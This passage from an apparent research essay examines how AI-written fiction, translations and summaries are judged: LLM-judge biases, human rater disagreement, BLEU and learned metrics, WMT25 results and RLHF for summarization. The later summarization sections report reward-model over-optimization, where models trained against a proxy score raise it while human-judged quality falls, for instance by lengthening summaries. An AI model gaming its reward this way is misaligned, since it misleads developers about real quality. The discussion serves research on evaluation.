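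*Beyond Correctness* (2025) reports much weaker results for subjective writing preferences. Fourteen language models used as judges averaged 53.9%, and reward models averaged 58.2%. Individual models varied widely. The best language model reached 68.7% on English texts, not far below the LitBench result, and the best reward model reached 81.8%. A developer who picks a judge without testing it on the relevant kind of writing could easily end up with one that performs close to chance.

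Adding LLM judges doesn't improve accuracy the way adding human readers does in the calculation above. Nine independent readers who are each right 75% of the time make a panel that is right 95% of the time. Nine runs of one LLM judge would mostly repeat the same mistakes, and so might nine different models. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), experts and two LLM judges compared literature reviews produced by AI agents. Experts agreed with each other 86% of the time on overall usefulness, so the task was not too subjective to judge. The LLM judges agreed with each other more than 70% of the time on every aspect, even those on which they matched the experts poorly. Two judges with independent errors who were each right 55% of the time would agree only about half the time, so the higher agreement suggests that the LLM judges share a bias. *LitReview Arena* suggests that both rewarded polish and formatting,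 and gave too little weight to whether the cited literature supported the claims.

For the same reason, agreement among LLM judges is weak evidence that they are right. *One Model, Many Modes* (2026) used five LLM judges to grade 950 creative responses. Their agreement was 0.59 for quality and 0.65 for novelty, on a scale similar to kappa. Both figures are higher than the average kappa for the human experts in *Art or Artifice?*, but *One Model, Many Modes* did not compare its judges with human readers.

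LLM judges share a bias towards AI writing. Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, had people and an LLM judge rate 100 human stories and 100 stories by five language models, without saying who wrote them. People gave the human stories 3.16 out of 5 for creativity and the AI stories 3.27, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The LLM judge gave the human stories 4.90 and every AI story a perfect 5. Training an AI writer on these scores couldn't improve it, because every story it wrote would earn the same reward.

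The judge in that experiment was also poor at ranking the human stories. The rank correlation between its scores and people's ratings was 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. Ignoring ties, 0.23 means the judge and the readers put about 62% of story pairs in the same order. The highest value, 0.31, was for elaboration, which depends partly on visible features such as length and detail. These figures may understate what the judge could do with a better scale or with pairs to compare, because scores bunched near the maximum make high correlations difficult and people's own ratings are noisy.

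Newer models still favor AI writing, even in direct comparisons. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol compared sections of academic papers by human experts with versions written by the same two models. They chose the AI version in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases, depending on which model wrote and which judged. *Aligning Autoresearch* treats this as a failure because it assumes that the experts wrote better. That assumption is plausible for published work, but only a blind comparison by other experts could confirm it.

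*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) found little evidence that post-training, by making a model's writing more predictable, also teaches the model to prefer predictable writing when it acts as a judge. In the two model families tested, post-training made the models' stories more predictable but hardly changed how much the models favoured predictable stories as judges. However, when asked which of two stories was more creative, every post-trained judge failed a basic competence check that the models without post-training passed. Given scrambled text, some judges kept choosing the same answer position.

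Fame may be another source of bias. In *What is Good?*, Moëll (2026) had the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 rate 30 passages by writers ranging from Nobel laureates to anonymous forum posters. In its reasoning, the model named the author or the work for six passages, all literature or well-known journalism. It did so for four of the five literary passages, and those four averaged 9.5 out of 10. The fifth, by James Baldwin, got 8. The sample is too small to separate the effect of reputation from that of quality. Fame alone can't explain the scores, though, because they fell sharply when Moëll damaged the structure or voice of famous passages.

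The most favourable result comes from *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), in which five experts and an LLM judge compared ten pairs of AI-written research reports. Two experts agreed with each other only 58% of the time, while the judge agreed with an individual expert 68% of the time and with the majority in eight of the ten pairs. The judge can agree with experts more often than they agree with each other if it is less noisy than a single expert. If a right answer exists and errors are independent, 58% agreement means that each expert is right about 70% of the time, and a majority of five would still be wrong for one pair in six. With only ten pairs, the confidence interval for the judge's 68% runs from 54% to 80%, which includes the experts' 58%.

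On this evidence, LLM judges have made prose very cheap to evaluate, but reliable judgments of literary merit are still costly. A judge that agrees with readers on 73% of pairs may be good enough to discard weak drafts. Using it as a training reward is riskier, because the writing model can learn to produce whatever the judge overrates.

### Error or taste?

All of these comparisons treat human preferences as the standard, but people disagree with each other too. One reader may find the last sentence of the Mill Lane paragraph moving while another finds it mawkish. Either one of them is wrong or they just have different tastes.

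Suppose 60% of readers choose text A over text B. This could be because A is better and each reader has a 60% chance of noticing, or because 60% of readers always prefer texts like A and 40% always prefer texts like B. With one choice per reader, the data look the same in both cases, and a reward model fitted with the Bradley-Terry formula would score A about 0.41 higher than B. A model trained to write like A gives everyone the better text if the disagreement comes from error, but if it comes from taste, the model always gives 40% of readers the text they like less.

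Asking the same readers again later would help to distinguish random errors from stable tastes. Readers making random errors around a right answer would repeat their earlier choice only 52% of the time, while readers with stable tastes would nearly always repeat it. But a reader who always mistakes ornate language for good writing would also be consistent. One could then point out the weakness and see whether the reader changes their mind.

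Some of the disagreement looks like error, or at least like confusion about the question. Spangher, Ho and colleagues reviewed published measurements of human agreement and found that the high values came almost entirely from trained coders using fixed definitions. Three such coders reached an agreement of 0.82 on whether television scenes contained absurd humour, while three comedians who rated the originality of 240 jokes reached a kappa of 0.19. Training and definitions can remove misunderstandings, but they can also produce agreement by making everyone apply the same taste. Raters with different politics also agreed much less about the target of a satire or the tone of a roast, which is hard to attribute to carelessness.

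Experts may agree partly because they share a taste. Chakrabarty and colleagues acknowledge that their panel had a background in "highbrow" literary fiction, and that the tests could undervalue a story told from a single viewpoint or in a traditional form. Ordinary readers might want such a story. For them, the experts' shared standard would be a bias, and hiring more experts from the same writing programmes wouldn't reduce it.

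There is also good evidence that tastes overlap. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to predict which texts people had rewarded with votes, prizes or publication. They divided the predictable part of these preferences into what a program can check, what a written criterion can express and what a model can learn only from examples. The rest is personal taste and noise. On Reddit stories, where success meant upvotes, a model using programs and written criteria ranked a randomly chosen successful story above an unsuccessful one about 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A model trained directly on the stories reached 79%, although that fell towards 73% as the researchers removed clues unrelated to quality. Neither model could have beaten guessing on new stories if taste were purely personal.

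Criteria captured only 57% of the predictable preference in crowd-rated stories, but all of it in experts' lists of the best stories. Expert selections are therefore easier to turn into a rubric, but not necessarily better, and a reward built on them would serve readers who share the experts' standards.

A single reward for all readers is sensible to the extent that their disagreement is error, and developers can improve it by paying for more judgments or more careful readers. When tastes differ, adding readers won't reveal a single right answer, and Wei's first criterion, that everyone agrees on what a good solution is, fails however much developers spend. A single reward then favours the majority's taste, or a compromise that few readers would have chosen. Douglas's friend reduced the number of people giving feedback, which is the opposite of what the majority-vote calculation implies.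 That makes sense if a few readers with similar tastes give a clearer target than many readers with different ones. Developers could train separate rewards for different groups of readers, but each group would have to supply its own judgments.

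## Translation: the same kind of check with different amounts of data

A translation has to match its source's meaning, so readers have more of a shared standard for judging it than they do for a short story. Translation also comes close to a natural experiment on data and checking. Someone who checks a translation from English compares two texts and looks for mistakes, which is much the same work in Russian as in Icelandic. But the amount of text a model can learn from differs by orders of magnitude between languages. If quality rises with the amount of text while checking stays the same, that supports the data account.

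### From BLEU to learned metrics

Translation has had a cheap automatic check since 2002, when Kishore Papineni and colleagues at IBM introduced BLEU. It compares a machine's translation with a reference translation, normally written by a person. A program counts what share of the machine's single words also occur in the reference, and does the same for sequences of two, three and four words. It then combines the four shares, p₁ to p₄:

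BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP is a penalty for translations that are shorter than the reference, and is 1 for all others. Suppose the reference is "The old bridge has been closed since spring", and two systems translate the same source sentence:

| Translation | Single words | Pairs | Triples | Fours | BLEU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "The old bridge has been open since spring" | 7/8 | 5/7 | 3/6 | 2/5 | 0.59 |
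| "They shut the old bridge in the spring" | 4/8 | 2/7 | 1/6 | 0/5 | 0 |

The first translation reverses the meaning but scores 0.59, while the second is a fair paraphrase but scores 0. Such errors partly cancel out over thousands of sentences, so BLEU scores can separate a good system from a bad one, but the score for any single sentence is unreliable.

Professional translators can do better by using Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). They mark each error, choose a category such as mistranslation or grammar, and label it minor or major. A program then adds up the penalties. A common version takes off 1 point for a minor error and 5 for a major one, so the first translation would lose 5 points for "open" instead of "closed", and the second might lose none.

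The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which compares translation systems every year, now mostly uses a simpler method called Error Span Annotation (ESA). Raters mark minor and major errors, then score the passage from 0 to 100. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova et al., 2025) lists about 106,000 of these ratings for 14 language pairs. Each rating took about 72 seconds on average, for a total of around 2,100 hours.

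Learned metrics such as COMET and MetricX are much faster. They are in effect reward models, trained on past human ratings of translations. Some need a reference translation, but quality estimation metrics need only the source, so they can score translations of any text. Developers can also have a general-purpose LLM score translations.

These scores are more reliable for whole systems than for single passages. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, 2025) reports that large language models did well at scoring systems, while established metrics with access to a reference did better on individual segments. For each translated paragraph, Kocmi and colleagues compared which tenth of the field five automatic scores would place it in. In 24% of cases, the highest and lowest placements were at least six tenths apart, so at least one score must have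 been badly wrong.

### How far quality follows data

Kocmi and colleagues had people rate translations in 16 language pairs. The table compares professional human translations from English with those of three general-purpose models from 2025, which their developers have since replaced. The grouping by amount of text is approximate.

| Into | Available text | Human translation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude 4 |
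| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese | High | 82.1 | 83.8 | 84.0 | 86.9 |
| Russian | High | 70.5 | 83.4 | 76.2 | 75.9 |
| Estonian | Medium | 83.1 | 78.8 | 72.2 | 53.0 |
| Icelandic | Medium | 87.5 | 77.6 | 68.0 | 47.8 |
| Bhojpuri | Low | 92.6 | 94.9 | 82.8 | 83.2 |
| Maasai | Low | 9.6 | 9.8 | Not rated | 7.7 |

Different people rated each language, so the scores are best compared within a row. Claude 4 scored about 5 points above the human translations in Chinese and Russian, but 30 points below them in Estonian and 40 below in Icelandic. The drop was larger for IRB-MT, a system that prompts a small model, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, without further training. It scored 5 or 6 points below the human translations in Chinese and Russian, 51 below in Estonian and 67 below in Icelandic.

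Gemini's deficit in Icelandic was only 10 points, so scarce text limits some models much more than others. Google may have collected more Icelandic text, or a larger model may apply more of what it learned from other languages. The scores don't show which explanation is right.

Bhojpuri is a clear exception to the pattern. Tens of millions of people in northern India and Nepal speak it but write relatively little of it online. It is closely related to Hindi and uses the same script, so models can probably reuse much of what they learned from Hindi. Maasai has no close relative that is as well documented. When asked to translate into Maasai, systems often wrote Swahili, which many Maasai people speak but which belongs to a different language family.

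The number of languages a system covers is a poor measure of how well it translates them. Meta's NLLB-200 supports 200 languages, but Brookings' *Can small language models revitalize Indigenous languages* notes that it can miss local context in languages with little text. A smaller version of NLLB-200 scored 24.1 in Icelandic at WMT 2025. *Omnilingual MT* (2026) extends machine translation to 1,600 languages, and it will be hard to find anyone to rate the results for many of them. *WMT26 General MT shared task* (Kocmi, 2026) announced harder cases for WMT, with new tests in Northern Sámi, Ladin and Ligurian.

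### Does checking differ too?

A defender of the verification thesis can object that languages with little text also have few qualified raters and unreliable metrics. Weak translations into those languages would then fit the verification thesis and the data account equally well.

For Maasai, the objection is right. Professional translators' work scored 9.6 out of 100, and different raters' scores had a correlation of only 0.17. Either the human translations or the ratings were very bad, and in both cases the scores are a poor measure of how well AI translates Maasai. Kocmi and colleagues also replaced their usual metrics with chrF++ for Bhojpuri and Maasai, because nobody has established that the usual ones work for those languages. chrF++ is a relative of BLEU that also counts shared sequences of characters.

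The other languages allow a better test. The last column below is the rank correlation between the automatic and human rankings of 18 systems, calculated from the published results without the human translations. A value of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Into | Correlation between raters | Automatic and human rankings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Icelandic | 0.69 | 0.95 |
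| Bhojpuri | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Estonian | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| Russian | 0.36 | 0.69 |
| Chinese | 0.23 | 0.68 |
| Maasai | 0.17 | 0.28 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 0.96 | −0.27 |

Checks seem to have worked at least as well in Icelandic and Estonian as in Chinese and Russian, yet most systems translated much less well into Icelandic and Estonian. Raters also took less time per passage in Icelandic (62 seconds) than in Chinese (96 seconds). This favours differences in data as an explanation for how good models are now, but not for how fast they are improving.

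The correlations need some caution because it is easier to rank systems that differ a lot. Icelandic systems scored from 10 to 78, while the Chinese ones all fell between 70 and 89. As with the short stories, a high correlation doesn't show that a metric would score the better of two decent drafts higher.

Scarce text can also weaken the metrics, since a language model has to know a language to judge translations into it. One of the LLM judges, Cohere's Command A, was not optimized for Icelandic. It scored the human translations into Icelandic 15 points lower than GPT-4.1 did, although the human raters preferred those translations to every AI system's. So data and checking are not fully independent, even in this comparison.

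The human check was reliable for Egyptian Arabic, where three raters agreed almost perfectly, but the automatic ranking tended to put better systems lower. Many systems had written Modern Standard Arabic, the formal language of news and official documents, when the task called for the Egyptian dialect. Tencent's Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic ranking, but the raters gave it 3.2 out of 100, compared with 77.0 for GPT-4.1. Kocmi and colleagues point out that quality estimation metrics would probably miss this kind of error because developers don't usually give them the target language as input.

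Wei's own example of a language that AI translates badly is Tlingit, an Indigenous language of Alaska and western Canada. He counts abundant data separately from easy checking, and *Jason Wei — 3 Key Ideas in AI in 2025* places low-resource languages in the part of his Stanford talk about data. Founder Collective's *Asymmetry of Verification*, an investor's commentary on the talk, instead attributes the bad translations to a lack of examples to check them against.

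A fluent Tlingit speaker could probably judge a sentence as quickly as a Russian speaker could, but fluent Tlingit speakers are hard to find. *Ax toowú át wudikeen, my spirit soars* (Johnson, 2016) describes the language as critically endangered and in urgent need of new adult speakers. This shortage leaves few people to write texts or rate translations, including for training learned metrics. Poor Tlingit translation is therefore consistent with both a lack of data and difficulty in checking. Icelandic is a better test because it has less text than Russian but plenty of competent raters.

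### Have machines reached human parity?

In 2018, Hany Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft claimed that their system had reached human parity in translating news from Chinese into English. Bilingual crowd workers had scored its translations and those of professional translators sentence by sentence, and the difference in scores was not statistically significant.

Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk were one of two groups that soon re-examined the same translations. They asked professional translators to compare the human and machine versions, either as single sentences or as whole documents. The professionals preferred the human versions for both accuracy and fluency when they read whole documents, but showed no significant preference on accuracy when they read single sentences. If a system translates a company's name in two different ways, each sentence may be faultless on its own,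 and only someone who reads both will notice the inconsistency.

Antonio Toral and colleagues found that professional translators saw a wider gap between the human and machine versions than non-experts did. Toral's team also noticed that part of the Chinese test material had been translated from English. Translated text tends to be simpler than original writing, which makes it easier to translate back. The human translations were better than the machine translations on texts originally written in Chinese.

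WMT 2025 avoided most of these problems. It used difficult texts from several domains, in their original language, and showed raters whole documents or long extracts. Fifteen of the 16 language pairs included a human translation. The human translation ranked first alone in five of them (English into Egyptian Arabic, Estonian, Icelandic and Japanese, and Japanese into Chinese) and tied for first in English into Korean. In the other nine, at least one AI system ranked significantly higher than the human translation.

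The raters' expertise may still matter. Professional translators or linguists rated six of the 15 pairs, and the human translation came first or shared first place in five of those. A paid online crowd or a university team that included students rated the other nine, and the human translation came first in only one. This fits the 2018 rebuttals, but the two groups also rated different languages, and several agencies supplied the human translations, so we can't tell whether the raters caused the difference.

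A re-rating of Serbian translations supports both sides. A machine translation researcher with translation experience re-rated 40 documents in nine versions and found that the official raters had missed words that don't exist in Serbian and had marked correct passages as errors. But Gemini still scored clearly better than the human translation.

The human translations were ordinary agency work, without the extra editing that a published book or a sworn legal translation would get. On this evidence, the best systems of 2025 could match or beat such work in many well-resourced languages, though not all. The evidence doesn't show that they match the best professionals. The references in WMT 2026 won't allow a clean comparison with human translation, because any references will be machine translations that people have edited or a program has selected (WMT, 2026).

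### Training and selecting on metrics

Learned metrics take little compute to run, so developers can use them as rewards or to pick the highest-scoring of several translations a model writes. In both cases, the metric is no longer an independent test of the result. Before the human results were available, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* that their automatic ranking might favour systems that use metrics to select translations.

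Shy-hunyuan-MT's developers went further and trained it by reinforcement learning with GRPO, using a version of COMET and an LLM judge as the reward. It came first in the automatic ranking for every language pair except English into Bhojpuri. In the human ranking, its median place among AI systems was fourth, and it came first only in Korean.

Fourth place is still impressive for a model with 7 billion parameters, far fewer than some of the systems it beat. Its translations also scored higher than the human ones in seven language pairs. Training on an imperfect metric may well have helped, but the raters didn't see a version without that training, so the results can't show how much it helped.

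Cohere's entries come closer to a before-and-after comparison. CommandA-WMT is based on the company's general model, Command A, but adds preference training and minimum Bayes risk decoding, which generates several translations and keeps the one most similar to the rest, usually according to a metric. In the table below, automatic scores start at 1 for the best system, so lower is better, while higher is better for human scores. The table leaves out Korean, where raters used MQM, and Maasai, where both versions scored below 2.

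| Language pair | Automatic rank, Command A | Automatic rank, CommandA-WMT | Human score, Command A | Human score, CommandA-WMT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English–Czech | 8.8 | 3.6 | 76.4 | 82.6 |
| English–Ukrainian | 7.4 | 3.9 | 84.0 | 86.3 |
| English–Italian | 8.4 | 2.6 | 73.2 | 75.5 |
| Czech–Ukrainian | 4.6 | 1.3 | 86.4 | 88.7 |
| Czech–German | 4.8 | 2.1 | 86.8 | 85.6 |
| English–Egyptian Arabic | 8.6 | 4.1 | 74.0 | 34.6 |

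The automatic result improved in every language pair. Human scores rose in four pairs, though the gain in Italian was not statistically significant. They fell slightly in German and by more than half in Egyptian Arabic, so anyone relying on the automatic results would have expected a better Egyptian Arabic translator and got a much worse one. The two versions received different prompts, so training and selection may not account for the whole difference.

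Other gains from learned metrics have held up with human raters. In *Cross-lingual Human-Preference Alignment for Neural Machine Translation with Direct Quality Optimization*, Uhlig, Wuebker and colleagues (2025) trained a multilingual translation model using a quality estimation metric in place of human preferences. Human evaluation confirmed the improvement, and quality also rose in languages left out of this training. So a metric can be a useful reward as long as developers test the result with people who had no part in producing the score.

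Newer systems rely more on LLM judges. In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026), a model writes a series of candidate translations, LLM judges compare them in pairs, and the candidate with the most votes wins. The paper reports a very clear improvement over scoring each candidate separately on the WMT 2025 texts, but this offline evaluation doesn't replace a fresh comparison by human raters. The judges may also become cheaper to run, since the title of the WMT 2026 evaluation findings, listed in *Hy-MT3* (2026), calls compact open models "competitive quality evaluators".

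### Literary translation

Literature received the highest scores at WMT 2025, although it might seem the hardest thing to translate. The best system in each language averaged 98.4 on literary passages and 88.9 on news in Japanese, and 98.3 and 87.7 in Chinese. Kocmi and colleagues offer two explanations. They had picked the most difficult news articles but had too few stories to do the same for literature. The English source was two chapters of a single amateur story from a fan fiction site. Raters were also looking for errors, and an error-free translation can still lose the author's voice.

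A novelist might use the word "small" six times in one paragraph to make a house feel cramped. A translator who replaces it with six elegant synonyms loses that effect, but may make no error that a rater would mark. A metric trained on ratings from people who were counting errors won't measure that loss either. A translation system trained on such a metric would learn to avoid mistakes, but it could also learn to remove deliberate oddities that look like mistakes.

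The Serbian re-rating shows that an error count can leave out a translation's strengths. The researcher also marked passages that departed from the source's wording but kept its meaning and sounded completely natural. These passages made up 5.7% of the words in the translation by GemTrans, a system from the middle of the official ranking, compared with about 4.2% for the human translation and 3.5% for Gemini. GemTrans also had errors in 9.6% of its words, many of them grammatical. A publisher might prefer to start from its livelier draft and correct the grammar, but choosing by error score would rule that draft out.

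Ran Zhang, Wei Zhao and Steffen Eger, in *How Good Are LLMs for Literary Translation, Really?* (2025), compared published human translations of literature with versions by language models. Professional translators strongly preferred the human versions, but automatic metrics seldom ranked them first. Student raters who used MQM also missed much of the difference, and did better when they chose the best and worst versions instead. The checking method therefore mattered even when people did the checking.

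Developers could instead have literary translators compare translations of whole chapters, and reward the model based on their judgments. If a chapter takes 20 minutes to read, a translator needs an hour to read the original and two translations, about 50 times as long as the average WMT rating takes.

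## Summarization: the same data with different feedback

In translation, checking works much the same way across languages while the amount of training text varies. Summarization allows the opposite comparison, because researchers can take one pretrained model and change only the feedback it gets afterwards. If its summaries improve, the improvement can't come from more pretraining text.

### Learning from comparisons of summaries

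OpenAI ran an early experiment of this kind on Reddit posts. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) collected 123,169 posts, each with a summary of 24 to 48 tokens written by the post's author. They first fine-tuned pretrained models with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters to predict these summaries token by token, which gave them supervised models to compare against.

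Contractors then compared pairs of summaries of the same post, 64,832 pairs in all, and the researchers fitted a reward model to their choices with the Bradley-Terry formula. In the last step, reinforcement learning made high-scoring summaries more likely, with a penalty for drifting away from the supervised model:

R = r − λ × log(p_new / p_supervised)

Here r is the reward model's score for a summary, p_new and p_supervised are the probabilities that the two models give it, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty keeps new summaries similar to those in the reward model's training data, where its scores are most reliable.

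The main measure was how often people preferred a model's summary to the poster's own. The 1.3-billion-parameter model reached 61% after training on feedback, while a supervised model ten times as large reached only 43%. The 6.7-billion-parameter model reached about 70%. Its summaries tended to be longer than the posters', and correcting for length lowered the figure to about 65%. This model also summarized news articles almost as well as a model of the same size trained on news summaries, although it had trained only on Reddit posts.

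These gains came from noisy judgments. Researchers on the project agreed with each other on 73% of pairs, and contractors agreed with researchers on 77% after detailed instructions and regular comments on their work. If the disagreement between researchers was random error, each researcher chose correctly about 84% of the time, and a choice that reliable carries at most 0.36 bits. All 64,832 choices therefore contained at most about 23,000 bits, as much as eight essays of 1,000 tokens provide during pretraining, but collecting the choices took thousands of hours.

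The experiment didn't compare the feedback models with models trained on an equivalent amount of high-quality human summaries, which is the comparison that matters most to the data account. Stiennon and colleagues couldn't also collect those summaries because the judgments cost so much. They trained the supervised models on summaries by ordinary Reddit users, which raters gave the top score only 23% of the time, compared with 45% for summaries by the larger feedback model. Better examples might have closed part of the gap between the supervised and feedback models.

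### Instruction tuning or size?

Instruction tuning is post-training on many tasks phrased as instructions, using worked examples, human feedback or both. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023) asked whether this training or model size explained why language models summarize news well. Crowd workers rated summaries by ten models, with three ratings per summary. The table gives some results for articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*. The faithfulness score is the share of summaries that raters judged faithful to the article, and the other two scores run from 1 to 5.

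| Summaries by | Parameters | Faithfulness | Coherence | Relevance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3, instruction only | 175 billion | 0.76 | 2.65 | 3.50 |
| GPT-3, with five example summaries | 175 billion | 0.99 | 3.95 | 4.34 |
| Instruct Ada, instruction only | 350 million | 0.88 | 4.02 | 4.26 |
| Instruct Davinci, instruction only | 175 billion | 0.99 | 4.15 | 4.60 |
| The news sites (reference summaries) | – | 0.84 | 3.20 | 3.94 |

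Given only an instruction, the tuned Instruct Ada beat an untuned model 500 times its size. (The tuned models' sizes are inferred from the names OpenAI gave them.) But with five examples in the prompt, the untuned GPT-3 came close to Instruct Davinci. So most of the skill must have come from pretraining, and instruction tuning mainly got the model to use it on request. Without the examples, GPT-3 often ignored the instruction. After one summary, it added a question about the article's main idea.

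Poor examples could also make a model's summaries less faithful. For BBC articles, the dataset used the bolded opening sentences as reference summaries, and raters found only 37% of them faithful to the rest of the article. When the prompt included five of these reference summaries, Instruct Davinci's faithfulness score fell from 0.97 to 0.77. This supports the data account's claim that the quality of examples matters.

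Instruction tuning combines several changes, so it isn't a clean test of feedback. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the gain could come from better example summaries, from training on human preferences or from practice on many tasks at once, and their experiment can't separate these. A later comparison of 19 small models, *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (2025), found that most summarized about equally well before and after instruction tuning. The untuned versions were often more factually consistent. One possible explanation is that newer pretraining data already contains many instructions and answers, which would leave less for tuning to add.

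Zhang and colleagues paid competent freelance writers $4 per article for summaries of about 50 words. Other freelancers, and one of the writers, compared these with summaries from the best model, Instruct Davinci, without knowing which was which. Overall, they liked both equally. They agreed little on which summary was better (0.07 on a scale similar to kappa) and more on which contained more facts (0.32). Individual judges had stable preferences for one style or the other, so much of the disagreement was probably taste. Once summaries are this good, readers' overall preferences provide little further information for improving a single reward meant for all of them.

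### Was the feedback a cheap check?

The Reddit experiment seems to support the verification thesis, since quality rose when the developers added a way to tell good summaries from bad ones. But the judgments were slow and noisy, and the thesis predicts slow progress under those conditions. They were still enough for a small model to outperform both a much larger one and the people whose summaries it had imitated, so the result counts against the strong claim that slow, noisy checking prevents fast progress.

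It is weaker evidence against the data account. The freelancers took 12 to 15 minutes per article, so they could write 4,000 to 5,000 good summaries in a thousand hours. Nobody knows whether OpenAI would have done better by using its thousands of hours to collect such summaries.

The larger reward model agreed with contractors on 66.5% of pairs of news summaries, and contractors agreed with each other on 66.9%, so the model was about as reliable as one more contractor and far cheaper. A defender of the verification thesis could therefore call it a cheap check. But if a check that developers build from costly judgments counts as cheap, then almost any task that people can judge with some consistency has a cheap check, and the thesis would imply fast progress nearly everywhere. A more useful question is how much improvement such a check can support before it fails.

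### When the score rises and quality falls

Stiennon and colleagues tested this by training several models against an early version of their reward model, with penalties of different strengths. With light training, people liked the summaries better. With more training, the reward model predicted further improvement, but people liked the summaries less and less, a pattern called over-optimization. Eventually the reward model's predictions were negatively correlated with people's choices.

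It happens because the reward model scores some summaries too highly, and harder training exploits more of these errors. One error concerned length. Contractors had made small edits that improved summaries. When an edit also made the summary shorter, other people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. A language model trained against the reward model could therefore raise its score by adding words. When models were trained against ROUGE, the word-overlap score, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than with the reward model.

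Measuring the whole curve with human judges would be expensive, so in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model instead and treated its scores as true quality by definition. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, then optimized a language model against the smaller ones. The tasks were general instructions rather than summarization. They compared reinforcement learning with best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n drafts and the reward model picks one.

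Their formulas depend on how far the optimized model has moved from the original. The usual measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(p_new / p_original) over texts from the new model. For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n, with natural logarithms. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in true quality is:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d × (α − β × d)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d × (α − β × log d)

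The gain R is in standard deviations of true quality. α reflects how much quality improves per unit of d early on, and β reflects how strongly the reward model's errors reduce quality as the new texts become less like those the model was trained on. Both constants depend on the reward model and take different values in the two formulas. The table shows best-of-n with illustrative values of α = 0.8 and β = 0.2.

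| Drafts (n) | KL divergence | d | Gain in true quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| About 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| About 150 | 4 | 2 | 0.8 |
| About 22,000 | 9 | 3 | 0.6 |

Quality peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2. Beyond that, more drafts lower quality, and the best of 22,000 drafts is no better than the best of six. The reward model's score would rise throughout, roughly in proportion to d.

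Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from experiments with up to 1,000 drafts, and its predictions held for up to 60,000. One prompt was a riddle about something full of holes that holds water. The highest-scoring of 10 drafts was "A sponge", and the highest-scoring of 100 described a tornado. The reward model's score rose from 0.23 to 0.90 between the two, while true quality fell from 0.48 to −0.34. Results for single prompts are noisy, and on this one quality recovered with far more drafts. On average, larger reward models had a smaller β, and more comparisons also helped.

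Some methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on people's choices. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that they over-optimize too, and that the reinforcement learning formula fits their results well when GPT-4's preferences stand in for true quality. Correcting for length didn't prevent over-optimization and may have made it worse.

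Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the peak depends on the number of comparisons, which Gao and colleagues had been unable to describe with a clean formula. They derived that the achievable gain is roughly proportional to

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developers allow. The smaller of the two quantities sets the limit. Developers who allow too little divergence waste some of the information in the comparisons, and those who allow too much risk over-optimization.

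Results from experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons fitted this formula well, even when noise had reversed a third of the choices. For the smallest reward model, log M fitted about as well as √(log M), but the gain clearly didn't grow in proportion to M. If the gain is proportional to √(log M), going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises it by only 40%, and doubling OpenAI's 64,832 comparisons would add about 3%.

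This is some of the best support for the ceiling reading of the verification thesis. Noisy judgments are enough for a substantial first gain, but each further gain needs many times more judgments. If the check were always right, M would no longer limit the gain, but the gain would still grow only with the square root of K.

The support is indirect, because a model again replaced the human judges, and the theory assumes that developers choose all the pairs in advance. Developers could instead collect new comparisons on the model's latest texts, where the reward model's errors are. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting reinforcement learning into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, would add β × d × log k to the final gain if α and β stayed the same. They didn't test this, and each round would require new human judgments.

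### Why judging can be easier to learn than writing

As described earlier, Swamy and colleagues got better summaries by using a reward model than by training directly on the same choices. They proved that the two approaches should give the same result if the writing model and the reward model can represent the same scoring rules and training always finds the best solution. The advantage must therefore come from how real models learn.

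They tested several explanations for the advantage. If the extra summaries helped only by making the training calculation easier, nearly tripling the number of posts should have helped further, but it barely did. The advantage also remained when all the training summaries came from a single model, which it shouldn't have if reward models were just better at using varied data. Reward models did predict people's choices on new pairs better than writing models did, even with the same starting point and training data, but this doesn't explain why they learn better.

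Swamy and colleagues use a maze to illustrate their answer, which is that judging is simpler to learn than writing. Judging a route only requires seeing whether it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while finding one requires knowing which way to turn at every point. Similarly, a judge can reject a summary for leaving out the main event, but a writer has to choose every word so that the main event fits in.

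The experiments with two-word summaries and ROUGE-L, in which the advantage nearly or completely disappeared, fit this explanation. With two words there is hardly any sequence to plan. The ROUGE-L scores had not simply reached their maximum, since another pass of direct training still raised them slightly.

The explanation also predicts that enough comparisons would remove the advantage, because they would show the writing model what to do in every situation. Summarization is apparently far from that point, since the advantage was about the same on small fractions of the data as on all of it. Swamy and colleagues expect a larger advantage on tasks that need longer planning, but they didn't test this. Long texts can be hard to judge as well as to write.

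### Checking a summary against a page or a book

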